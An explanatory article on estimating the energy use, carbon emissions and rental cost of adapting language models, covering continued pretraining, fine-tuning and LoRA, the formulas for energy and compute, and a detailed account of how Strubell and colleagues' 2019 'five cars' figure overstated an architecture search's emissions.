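# Estimating the carbon footprint and cloud cost of adapting language models to new domains

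## Adapting a model, and the quantities used to measure its cost

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most take one that somebody else has released and train it further so that it works better in a field such as medicine, law or finance. This further training is called adaptation. It uses electricity, power stations emit greenhouse gases to generate that electricity, and whoever rents the computers pays for their use. People usually calculate the energy and emissions instead of metering them, and they estimate the rental cost from some of the same quantities.

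In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained each of eight Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, once through 7.3 million German medical documents, or about 9.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 31.35 hours on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Before this training, an AI system acting as judge clearly preferred the answers of an unadapted model twice the size. Afterwards the two were close to level, with the smaller model's score rising from 0.26 to 0.46.

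### Ways of adapting a model

The method in that example is continued pretraining. Pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training, in which it learns to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in ordinary, unlabelled text. Continued pretraining trains the model further with the same objective on different text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, called this domain-adaptive pretraining and tested it on eight classification tasks across four domains, including biomedical papers. It improved results whether labelled examples were scarce or plentiful. Further pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text, which they called task-adaptive pretraining, helped even after domain-adaptive pretraining. The cost of either depends mostly on the amount of text.

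Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the task it will perform, such as questions paired with good answers, and usually uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on step-by-step accounts of how official guidelines turn intensive-care measurements into scores for organ failure. The term "fine-tuning" is used inconsistently, however. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) surveyed 48 techniques and found it applied to updating every parameter, updating some layers while freezing the rest, and training only a small added module. These methods can differ a good deal in cost.

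The best-known method of the last sort is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Staniek and colleagues used. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA freezes all of the roughly 16.8 million numbers and adds the product of two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training changes only these two matrices, which together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and processor memory by a factor of three.

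LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trainable parameters, because every training example still has to pass through the whole frozen model. *OpenMed NER* (Panahi, 2025), which describes a set of models that pick out the names of diseases, drugs and genes, reports about 35 times fewer trained parameters but a speed-up of only two to three times. Panahi also used LoRA for continued pretraining, so the method does not require labelled examples.

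In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes processor time for generating the answers as well as for training on them. *ADEPT* (2025) names ProMed and EAG-RL as medical versions. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, judge that the whole procedure takes a small fraction of the computation used in pretraining, but they base this on an early pipeline for learning from human ratings, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Developers often call this stage post-training, though Afdideh and colleagues use the term more broadly, for all 48 techniques.

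The remaining option is to train a domain model from scratch. PubMedBERT started with untrained weights and used only biomedical text, whereas BioBERT, an early biomedical model, continued the training of a general model called BERT. Training from scratch requires all the computation of pretraining, while an adapted model builds on pretraining already done. Estimates for adapted models normally leave out that earlier computation. For example, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) counts only the fine-tuning phase for models built on another model. The omitted computation is huge at current model sizes. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a general model, took about 6 million processor-hours.

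| Run | Method | Text | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panahi, one model | Continued pretraining with LoRA | 90 million tokens, three passes | about 4 hours on one A100 |
| Staniek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning with LoRA | worked guideline examples | 60 hours on one A100 |
| Doll and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Continued pretraining | 9.5 billion tokens, one pass | 251 H100-hours |
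| *Apertus*, 70B | General model from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million GPU-hours |

### Units and ratios

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and it is measured in watts. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount of energy a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour. A chip drawing 400 watts uses one kilowatt-hour in two and a half hours, and a 2,000-watt kettle uses the same amount in thirty minutes. Specialists also confuse power and energy in print. The Apertus team, for example, writes of "5 GWh power usage" when it means 5 million kilowatt-hours of energy.

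A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used or reserved for one hour. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight H100s for 31.35 hours, or 250.8 GPU-hours. The unit does not account for the chip's speed. Doll and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 64 AMD MI250X processors for 30.63 hours, or 1,960 GPU-hours. That is nearly eight times as many GPU-hours as the H100 run, although the amount of arithmetic differed by only 7%. Some of the gap may come from how processors are counted, since each MI250X contains two dies that software lists as separate processors.

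Thermal design power, or TDP, is the heat output in watts that a chip's cooling must be able to handle. People often use it in place of measured power because it is listed on the chip's data sheet. The P100, an older Nvidia chip, has a TDP of 300 watts. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) measured an average of 271 watts per P100 processor, even including memory, fans and the host computer.

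Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, a data centre uses another half kilowatt-hour on cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Patterson and colleagues report an average PUE of 1.59 for the US in 2020 and a PUE of 1.11 for a Google site in Iowa.

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies far more than PUE does. One set of experiments in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) used 71 kWh, which produces 2.56 kg of emissions at the Swedish average of 36 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the 2020 US average of 429 grams, the total would have been about 30 kg. Emissions figures also depend on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average mix of the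 local grid, while market-based accounting uses the electricity that the operator has contracted to buy. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports Meta's figures for pretraining two Llama 4 models as 1,999 tons under location-based accounting and zero under market-based accounting.

Emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. A kilogram of methane, for example, counts as roughly 28 kg of CO2e over a century. Patterson and colleagues estimate that one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York emits about 1.2 tonnes. A comparison in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models, implies about 5 tonnes for a year's electricity in an American home.

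### The three formulas

Put together, these quantities give the energy, emissions and rental cost of a run:

Energy (kWh) = hours × processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1000

Emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Cloud cost = hours × processors × price per processor-hour

The first two follow Patterson and colleagues, who generalised the version that *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) had popularised. All three cover running the processors. They exclude manufacturing the hardware, later use of the model, and failed or exploratory runs unless someone adds the hours for those runs.

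The German medical run took 31.35 hours on eight H100s, according to the paper. The other inputs here are assumptions: each H100 drew 700 watts, the rating of the version Nvidia sells for large servers; the data centre had a PUE of 1.1; the electricity had the average carbon intensity of the US grid in 2020; and each H100 rented for $3 an hour. The run would then have used 31.35 × 8 × 700 × 1.1 ÷ 1000, or 193 kWh. Its emissions would have been 83 kg, about 7% of those from that return flight, and the bill would have been $752.

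Had the run taken half as long, its energy use, emissions and bill would all have halved, because hours and processor count enter every formula. The other inputs affect only some of the results. Electricity at the Swedish average would reduce the emissions to 7 kg and leave the bill at $752, while a rent of $6 an hour would double the bill and leave the emissions unchanged. Converting a bill into emissions therefore requires the hourly price, the power draw and the grid's carbon intensity. Power and price are separate inputs in the formulas, though they are loosely related in the market because newer chips tend to draw more power and rent for more. Electricity is still a small part of what a customer pays for. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's 193 kWh would cost $23.

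"Average watts per processor" can cover the chip alone, as the 700 watts above do, or also include the host computer and cooling. Staniek and colleagues started from 0.4 kilowatts for their A100, which makes 24 kWh over 60 hours. They raised this to 30 kWh for the host computer's central processor and to 35 kWh for cooling, which gave 14 kg CO2e on a grid at 400 grams per kWh. Panahi multiplied 0.4 kilowatts by 12 hours and added nothing for the host or cooling, which gave 4.8 kWh and 1.16 kg. Adding a quarter for the host, as Staniek and colleagues did, would raise the German example from 193 kWh to about 241.

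### Who makes the estimates, and from what

Researchers estimate these costs when choosing a method or model size. Doll and colleagues used 29 GPU-hours on their smallest Qwen2.5 model and 251 on the largest. The gain in judged answer quality per unit of computation was about twelve times higher for the smallest model. Accuracy on medical exam questions typically reached 90% of its eventual gain after 3.5 billion of the 9.5 billion tokens, so a run that stopped there would need little more than a third of the energy and rent. This estimate is rough, since it comes from six models and has wide margins of error, but it would still help a department plan within a fixed budget.

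Others need a figure for a report. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document training time, computation and "known or estimated energy consumption", which they may estimate from the computation if they don't know it. Most people who adapt a model don't have this duty, because they become providers only if the change takes more than a third of the original model's training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guideline threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 arithmetic operations, and a third of that is about 80 times what the German 7-billion-parameter run used. Anyone adapting a model still has to estimate the computation to know whether the duty applies. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that standards for documenting the energy are not yet available,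 and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes work towards a measurement framework and a possible energy label.

Most estimates are made after training, from the hardware and training time a paper reports, and papers often report too little. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of those from 2025, about 57% named a GPU model and 49% gave the number of GPUs too. Fewer papers report training time. In a hand-checked sample of 240 papers that mentioned GPUs, only 92 included any indication of consumption, such as the length of a run, the number of runs or the tokens processed. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* could take GPU-hours directly from published data for only 15% of the models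 in its database.

When the GPU-hours are known, papers tend to take the missing factors from other work. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) multiplies GPU-hours by TDP, an assumed PUE of 1.1 and the US carbon intensity for 2020, which was six years old by then. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) uses another team's calculation to convert 170,000 H100-hours into 42.63 tonnes of CO2, or 0.25 kg per GPU-hour, on the stated assumption that the hardware drew similar power. The final training runs in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* emitted 647 tonnes over 1.49 million GPU-hours, or 0.43 kg per GPU-hour. Borrowing that factor instead could have raised the estimate in *Cracks in the Foundation* by about 70%.

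## The Strubell et al. method and its best-known error

The practice of estimating a model's energy use from other people's published details largely began in 2019, when Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of training four well-known language models they had not built. These were the Transformer, a translation model whose design underlies most later language models; ELMo and BERT, which turn text into numerical representations for other programs to use; and GPT-2, which writes text. Their paper is also the source of the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. That figure was for an automated search through thousands of model designs, and it was about 88 times too high even for the search.

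### Sampling the power and borrowing the hours

Strubell and colleagues ran each model for a day at most, using the published code and its default settings. During each run they repeatedly queried nvidia-smi, an Nvidia tool that reports how many watts a graphics processor is drawing, and averaged the readings. They used Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) interface to get the central processor's average power draw. Measuring for so short a time assumes that power draw stays about the same throughout training, which is plausible because training repeats the same kind of step hundreds of thousands of times.

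For the length of the full run and the number of chips, they relied on whoever had done the training. The original papers supplied most of this, Nvidia had described its own run of BERT on GPUs, and the training time for GPT-2 came from its authors on Reddit. One equation combined the sampled watts with the borrowed hours:

p_t = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) ÷ 1000

Inside the brackets, p_c is the average power in watts drawn by all the CPUs, p_r is the average for the main memory, p_g is the average for a single GPU, and g is the number of GPUs in the full run. The paper never defines t, but it is the length of the run in hours. The result, p_t, is energy in kilowatt-hours, though Strubell and colleagues mistakenly call it the total power required at a given moment.

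The 1.58 is the PUE, which allows for cooling and other overhead. It comes from Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2018* (2018), an email survey of 867 data-centre operators and IT practitioners at company and service-provider sites. It is an industry-wide average, which Uptime Institute (2019) put at 1.67 a year later. Large cloud data centres did much better. In a follow-up, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) acknowledged that many cloud providers reported less than 1.2. They kept 1.58 because GPUs and similar hardware can give off up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers. This is a weak reason, because hotter hardware also uses more electricity, which raises both the numerator and the denominator of the PUE. For a run in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1, using 1.58 adds 44% to the energy estimate.

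A second equation turns the energy into pounds of emissions:

CO2e = 0.954 × p_t

Strubell and colleagues converted electricity use to emissions with the US Environmental Protection Agency's national average of 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. They thought this reasonable for cloud computing because the mix of energy sources at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, resembled the national one. In the follow-up, they halved the factor to 0.477 pounds because Amazon was by then reporting 50% renewable energy. This lowered their estimate for BERT from 1,438 pounds to 719, although both figures describe the same training run and the same electricity use.

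### The results, and the BERT row in full

The table below shows the 2019 results. The rows for TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning, have no energy or emissions figures because Google had not published how much power the chips drew.

| Model | Hardware listed | Watts | Hours | kWh | CO2e (lb) | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | 8 P100 | 1,416 | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–$140 |
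| Transformer, big size | 8 P100 | 1,515 | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
| ELMo | 3 P100 | 518 | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT, base size | 64 V100 | 12,042 | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
| BERT, base size | 16 TPU v2 | – | 96 | – | – | $2,074–$6,912 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 | – | 168 | – | – | $12,902–$43,008 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 | 1,515 | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |
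| Architecture search | 1 TPU v2 | – | 32,623 | – | – | $44,055–$146,848 |

Nvidia had trained BERT in 3.3 days, or 79.2 hours, on 64 V100s, the generation of chips after the P100. The table rounds this to 79, but its other entries come out only with the unrounded figure:

Energy: 12,041.51 W × 79.2 h × 1.58 ÷ 1000 = 1,507 kWh

Emissions: 1,507 kWh × 0.954 = 1,438 lb, or 652 kg

Processor time: 64 × 79.2 h = 5,069 GPU-hours

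Cloud cost: 5,069 × $0.74 = $3,751, and 5,069 × $2.48 = $12,571

The lower price is for pre-emptible capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, and the higher one is the on-demand rate. For a P100 the two rates were $0.43 and $1.46. The range in the last column therefore shows only how the customer might have rented the chips. It makes no allowance for error in the hours or the number of GPUs. (The TPU v2 rows work out only with a lower rate of $1.35, although the footnote on prices gives $1.46.)

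The weakest input is the power. Strubell and colleagues report it to the hundredth of a watt, but they measured it on a single Titan X, an Nvidia card sold mainly for desktop computers, rather than on a V100, and scaled up the result. They ran only ELMo on different hardware, three GTX 1080 Ti cards, which are similar to the GTX 1080s its developers had used, although the table lists P100s for ELMo too.

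For BERT, the sampled power comes to 188 watts per GPU, including the host. Nvidia's run used four DGX-2H servers. Shilov (2018) reports in *NVIDIA Unveils DGX-2H Server with 450W Tesla V100 GPUs* that each server holds 16 V100s rated at 450 watts and consumes up to 12 kilowatts, so four could have drawn 48 kilowatts, compared with the 12 in the table. Real training seldom reaches the maximum, but Patterson and colleagues found an average of 325 watts per V100, including the host, across two other models. At that rate, the BERT run would have used about 2,600 kWh. The equation also adds a little to the underestimate because it multiplies only the GPU term by g. As written, it counts the central processors and memory of one machine, however many servers the run needed.

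Patterson and colleagues checked the 2019 estimate for the big Transformer by training the model on P100s. They measured 296 watts per processor, compared with 189 under the 2019 method, and with nearly the same PUE their total was 316 kWh rather than 201. Their measurement included everything in the rack, such as the fans, power supplies and network switch, and their software differed. They also suspected that the Nvidia tool had sampled the power too rarely. It is unclear how much each of these contributed, but the method, best known for an overestimate, underestimated the energy use of this ordinary training run by about a third.

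Other researchers still treated the results as constants. *NetAdaptV2* (2021), which concerns the automated design of image-processing models, divides BERT's 1,438 pounds of CO2e by 64 × 79 GPU-hours to get 0.2844 pounds per GPU-hour, then multiplies that by the search time of each method it compares. This constant assumes a Titan X's power draw, the average data-centre efficiency from a 2018 survey and the average emissions of the American grid, regardless of the hardware used for those searches. Others applied the method to the biomedical model BioBERT.

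### The cost of everything before the final run

Strubell and colleagues had logs of all the training for one project, a model called LISA that they published in 2018, so they did not have to reconstruct its hours from someone else's paper. LISA labels the grammatical structure of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. Over 172 days, they ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small searches for good settings. The shortest job lasted three minutes, evidently because it crashed, and the longest lasted nine days. Together the jobs took 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly for six months.

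Training a single model took 120 GPU-hours, which would have cost $52 to $175 to rent at P100 prices. The whole project would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Emissions were 39 pounds for the single model and 78,468 pounds for the project. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that buying about 58 GPUs with their servers would cost $145,000 plus electricity. That was roughly half their estimate for renting on demand, and the machines could be reused for the next project.

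The case closest to adaptation, tuning an existing model for a new dataset, falls between the two extremes. Strubell et al. put this at 24 jobs, with a rental cost of $1,238 to $4,205 and an electricity bill of $118. The 24 is an estimate they do not explain, whereas the total of 4,789 comes from the logs. But the estimate is the better guide for anyone adapting a model. The full project used 2,000 times the processor time of one training run because it involved inventing a new model, which a hospital or law firm training an existing one does not need to do. Even so, a budget that covered only the last of 24 equal runs would leave out 96% of the cost.

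### The architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program generates variants of a model's design, trains each for a while, and alters the promising ones to produce the next set. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used this method at Google to improve on the Transformer. The search went through 15,000 variants and abandoned more than 13,000 at the first performance check. It took 979 million training steps in total, where a step is one adjustment of a model's weights after it processes a batch of text.

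Strubell and colleagues converted those steps into hours using the speed of the big Transformer, which had taken 84 hours on eight P100s for 300,000 steps. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on eight P100s. They multiplied this by 1,515 watts, 1.58 and 0.954 and got 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. That is about five times their figure for the lifetime emissions of an average American car, which was 126,000 pounds including fuel.

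Patterson and colleagues explained in 2021 that So and colleagues had saved time and money by searching with a smaller proxy instead of the big Transformer. The proxy models were the Transformer's base size, and each processed 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768. A single P100 could run 300,000 of these steps in 36 hours. Strubell and colleagues had assumed in 2019 that the same number of steps would take 84 hours on eight P100s, or 672 GPU-hours, which is 18.7 times too high. Correcting only this error, and keeping the same hypothetical P100s and average data centre, brings the estimate for the search to 15.2 tonnes.

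The rest of the gap comes from the chips and data centre the search actually used. It ran for about 32,600 chip-hours on Google's TPU v2 chips in a data centre in Georgia. Patterson and colleagues measured 208 watts per chip and used the site's PUE of 1.10 and carbon intensity of 0.431 kg per kilowatt-hour, which gave 7.5 megawatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes. For this work, the chips were about 3.3 times as energy-efficient as the P100s assumed in the estimate, and the data centre's lower overhead cut energy use by a further factor of 1.4. The carbon intensity of the electricity made almost no difference, because the site's figure was nearly the same as the American average.

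| Version of the estimate | CO2e (tonnes) | Overestimate in the 2019 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size models on P100s, average US data centre (2019) | 284 | – |
| Small models on P100s, average US data centre | 15.2 | 18.7 times |
| Small models on TPUs, Google's Georgia data centre | 3.2 | 88 times |

The factor of 88 that people usually quote combines two different things. A factor of 18.7 comes from a mistake about what the search did, which anyone can check because all the inputs are in papers published by 2019. The remaining factor of nearly five is the difference between the hypothetical setting that Strubell and colleagues openly assumed and the actual one, and it relies on Google's own measurements. Most of the researchers who wrote the correction worked at Google, and they included all three who wrote the original search paper, so they had an interest in a lower number as well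 as sole access to the machines.

The 2019 table itself contained a sign of the error. It has two rows for the search, one for GPUs and one for TPUs. The TPU row is about right because Strubell and colleagues based it on the base-size model, which takes ten hours for 300,000 steps on one TPU. (That makes 32,633 hours, which the table misprints as 32,623.) Renting GPUs cost 1.8 times as much as renting TPUs for BERT but 21 times as much for the search, a difference that better hardware could hardly explain. If they had known the TPU's rating of 280 watts and applied their own equations to that row, they would have estimated emissions of about 6 tonnes. Instead, they took the search's emissions from the GPU row, while their remark that it had cost at least $150,000 for a tiny gain in translation quality used the TPU row.

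The mistake is understandable given how So and colleagues described the search. They give the model size in one section, the tokens per chip in another and the number of steps in a third. They also wrote that they "could not find a proxy task that gave adequate signal", meaning that neither a smaller dataset nor much shorter training had predicted the final results well enough. A reader could easily conclude that the search used full-size models on the full task.

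The equations were sound and the arithmetic was correct. But a retrospective estimate of this kind multiplies several factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. Using the power figure for the wrong chip introduced an error of a factor of about 1.6 in the one case where a measurement is available for comparison, while misjudging the workload introduced an error of a factor of 18.7. An outsider with limited time should first establish what ran, how large each model was and how many chips it ran on, before trying to refine the PUE.

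The developers can settle such questions in a few lines, which is why Patterson and colleagues urged authors to publish energy and emissions themselves. *Primer* (2021), which reports a later architecture search at Google, does so and gives 2.06 tonnes. This figure was also calculated, by scaling the 3.2 tonnes using chip-days, PUE and carbon intensity, but by people who knew what they had run.

### How a search became "a model"

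The public mistook the emissions of an architecture search for those of training one model, and would have done so even without the numerical error. Researchers run an architecture search once for a type of problem and then reuse the design it finds, so its emissions shouldn't be counted as those of training a single model. The 2019 paper did mention the search by name, but its opening table put the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", a few lines below the lifetime emissions of a car.

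*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, reports that one of the original paper's authors posted that table on Twitter and the press picked it up from there. MIT Technology Review (2019) opened its article with the claim that training common large AI models can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. Further down, the article explained that the extreme emissions came from architecture search, and that BERT, the highest-emitting model without it, had emitted about 1,400 pounds. Later accounts left out this explanation. MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, for example, attributes the 626,000 pounds to "training a large deep-learning model".

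Researchers made the same mistake. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, counted more than 1,000 papers that cited the 2019 study for the emissions of machine learning. In some of these, researchers wrote that the Evolved Transformer, the design the search found, took over two million GPU-hours and millions of dollars to train. Training the medium-sized version takes 120 TPU-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kg, which Patterson and colleagues describe as 120,000 times less than the 2019 study's 284 tonnes. That comparison somewhat favours Google, because 2.4 kg is the figure after subtracting the clean energy the company buys for its Iowa data centre. Using the local grid's energy mix, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg, about 20,000 times less than 284 tonnes.

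People kept repeating the claim long after it was corrected. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 9% gave the five-car figure as the emissions from training a language model. By then the figure was too low for many large models trained from scratch. Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, more than four times the 284 tonnes, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much. The figure is still far too high for adaptation. The German medical run, at an estimated 83 kg, would have to be repeated about 3,400 times to emit 284 tonnes.

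## How much computation an adaptation run needs

Someone planning a run has no published GPU-hours to start from, but can predict them from the size of the model, the amount of text and the speed of the chips:

Operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

An operation is one multiplication or addition. The token count includes every token the model processes, so text processed twice is counted twice. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer advertises, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

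Continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, a run slightly larger than the German medical one, needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9), or 4.8 × 10^20, operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the number format that developers normally use for training. At 40% utilisation it performs 396 trillion per second, so the run takes 1.21 million GPU-seconds, or 337 GPU-hours. Eight H100s would finish in about 42 hours. At 20% utilisation the run takes 674 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on eight H100s.

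A fine-tuning run can be much shorter. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on consumer graphics cards, reports that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for two passes over a set of school maths problems took about 30 minutes on one such card, an RTX 4090.

A planner who looks up the real parameter count generally knows the number of parameters and tokens to within a few per cent. The count in a model's name is rounded; Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has about 7.6 billion parameters. Utilisation is much harder to know in advance, and the bill doubles if it turns out to be 20% instead of 40%.

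### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a model's parameters are entries in large matrices. In the forward pass, the chip processes a token by multiplying each entry by a number that represents the text and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. During training, the chip then compares the resulting prediction with the actual token and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error.

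At each matrix, the backward pass does two calculations, each the same size as the single one in the forward pass. One converts the error at the matrix's output into the error at its input, which the previous layer uses. The other produces the gradient, meaning the direction and amount by which each entry should change. Each of the three calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so training takes six operations per parameter for every token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the same count for an N-by-N matrix, where each calculation takes N² multiply-and-add steps.

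The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention needs arithmetic beyond what the parameters account for, and the amount per token grows with the length of the passage. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, uses a fuller formula:

Operations per token = 6 × (parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

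The embedding parameters form the table in which the model looks up each incoming token, and a lookup takes almost no arithmetic. Heads are the separate comparisons that run side by side within a layer. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, with 32 layers, 32 heads of size 128 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 57.9 billion operations per token, including 12.9 billion for attention. The simple rule gives 48 billion. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, attention would take only 3.2 billion operations and the formula would give 48.3 billion. That is close to the simple rule's result because the rule leaves out attention but counts the embedding table, and the two differences almost cancel out.

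The fuller formula overestimates the computation because it counts comparisons between each token and the whole sequence, whereas a model that predicts the next token compares each token only with earlier ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model in which separate documents in the same sequence also could not attend to each other, and reports that attention made up about 2% of the arithmetic. The simple rule is therefore good enough for ordinary documents, but it can substantially underestimate the computation for very long ones, such as complete case files.

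A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them, so only the parameters active for each token belong in the formula. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Thinking Machines used in some experiments, has about 30 billion parameters but activates roughly 3 billion per token. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take less than half the arithmetic of the 8-billion-parameter example.

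### What LoRA saves

LoRA freezes the original weights, so it doesn't compute gradients for them, which removes two of the six operations. The other four remain because the forward pass still uses every frozen weight, and backpropagation must still pass the error through those weights to reach the added matrices in earlier layers.

Thinking Machines puts LoRA's total for a matrix with N rows and N columns at 2N² + 6NR multiply-and-add steps, where R is the rank, or the width of the added matrices. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² steps. For the matrix with 4,096 rows and columns described earlier, LoRA at rank 16 takes 33.9 million steps instead of 50.3 million. It trains under 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning but does 67% of the arithmetic. At rank 256, it trains one-eighth as many numbers and does 79% of the arithmetic.

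LoRA would cut the 8-billion-parameter run from 337 GPU-hours to about 225 at the same utilisation, but it may not be able to learn enough from 10 billion tokens. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked solutions, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. They cite an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in typical training text at around 1 bit per token. At rank 256, LoRA adds 0.7 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, enough to store 1.4 billion bits, while the text contains about 10 billion. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a model can learn useful patterns without memorising every document, but the gap is wide enough to make LoRA a doubtful choice here. Needing 50% more tokens to learn the same amount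 would cancel the saving in arithmetic.

The saving in memory is much larger. Full training stores a gradient for every weight, along with two running averages used to set the size of each adjustment. Developers often use 4 bytes for each of these three numbers and 2 bytes for the weight itself. For 8 billion parameters, that comes to 112 gigabytes before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. With LoRA at rank 16, the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes and the gradients and running averages take less than 1 gigabyte, so a single H100 can handle a run that would otherwise need several. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the finished model, while LoRA requires only slightly more than running it.

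Using fewer chips doesn't in itself reduce GPU-hours, because one chip takes roughly eight times as long as eight. It can help indirectly, since chips that hold the whole model spend less time exchanging data and have room to process more text at once. This probably accounts for some of the two- to threefold speed-up Panahi reports, as the reduction in arithmetic alone could make training only about 1.5 times faster. The benefit is limited because large batches of examples are one of the main ways to keep a chip busy, and in some of Thinking Machines' experiments LoRA learned less well than full fine-tuning when each adjustment used a large batch.

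A 2026 preprint, *Green AI for Sustainable Question Answering*, compared the emissions of LoRA, full fine-tuning and retrieval on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. LoRA emitted less than full fine-tuning for both models tested, t5-small and DistilBERT. The preprint also reports that LoRA emitted 37.13% less on t5-small than on DistilBERT, but that figure doesn't measure LoRA's savings over full fine-tuning. Both models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and questions about Wikipedia don't represent a specialist field well, so the results are weak evidence about adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to medicine.

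Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search program adds relevant passages to each question, which moves computation from training to use. The preprint therefore looks for break-even points at different numbers of questions and frequencies of updating. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the operations rule gives a rough break-even point. Reading a token takes only the forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so if retrieval adds 1,000 tokens to each question, the added tokens would take as much arithmetic as the training run after 30 million questions. This estimate doesn't account for which method gives better answers.

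### The chip's peak speed

NVIDIA lists the H100's speed in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, as 1,979 TFLOP/s, with an asterisk because this speed requires sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. Weights in ordinary training have no such pattern, so the example uses half the listed speed, 989 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2022) gave both speeds when it announced the chip, with preliminary figures of 1,000 TFLOP/s without sparsity and 2,000 with it. Using 1,979 TFLOP/s with 40% utilisation would predict 168 GPU-hours, half the right answer.

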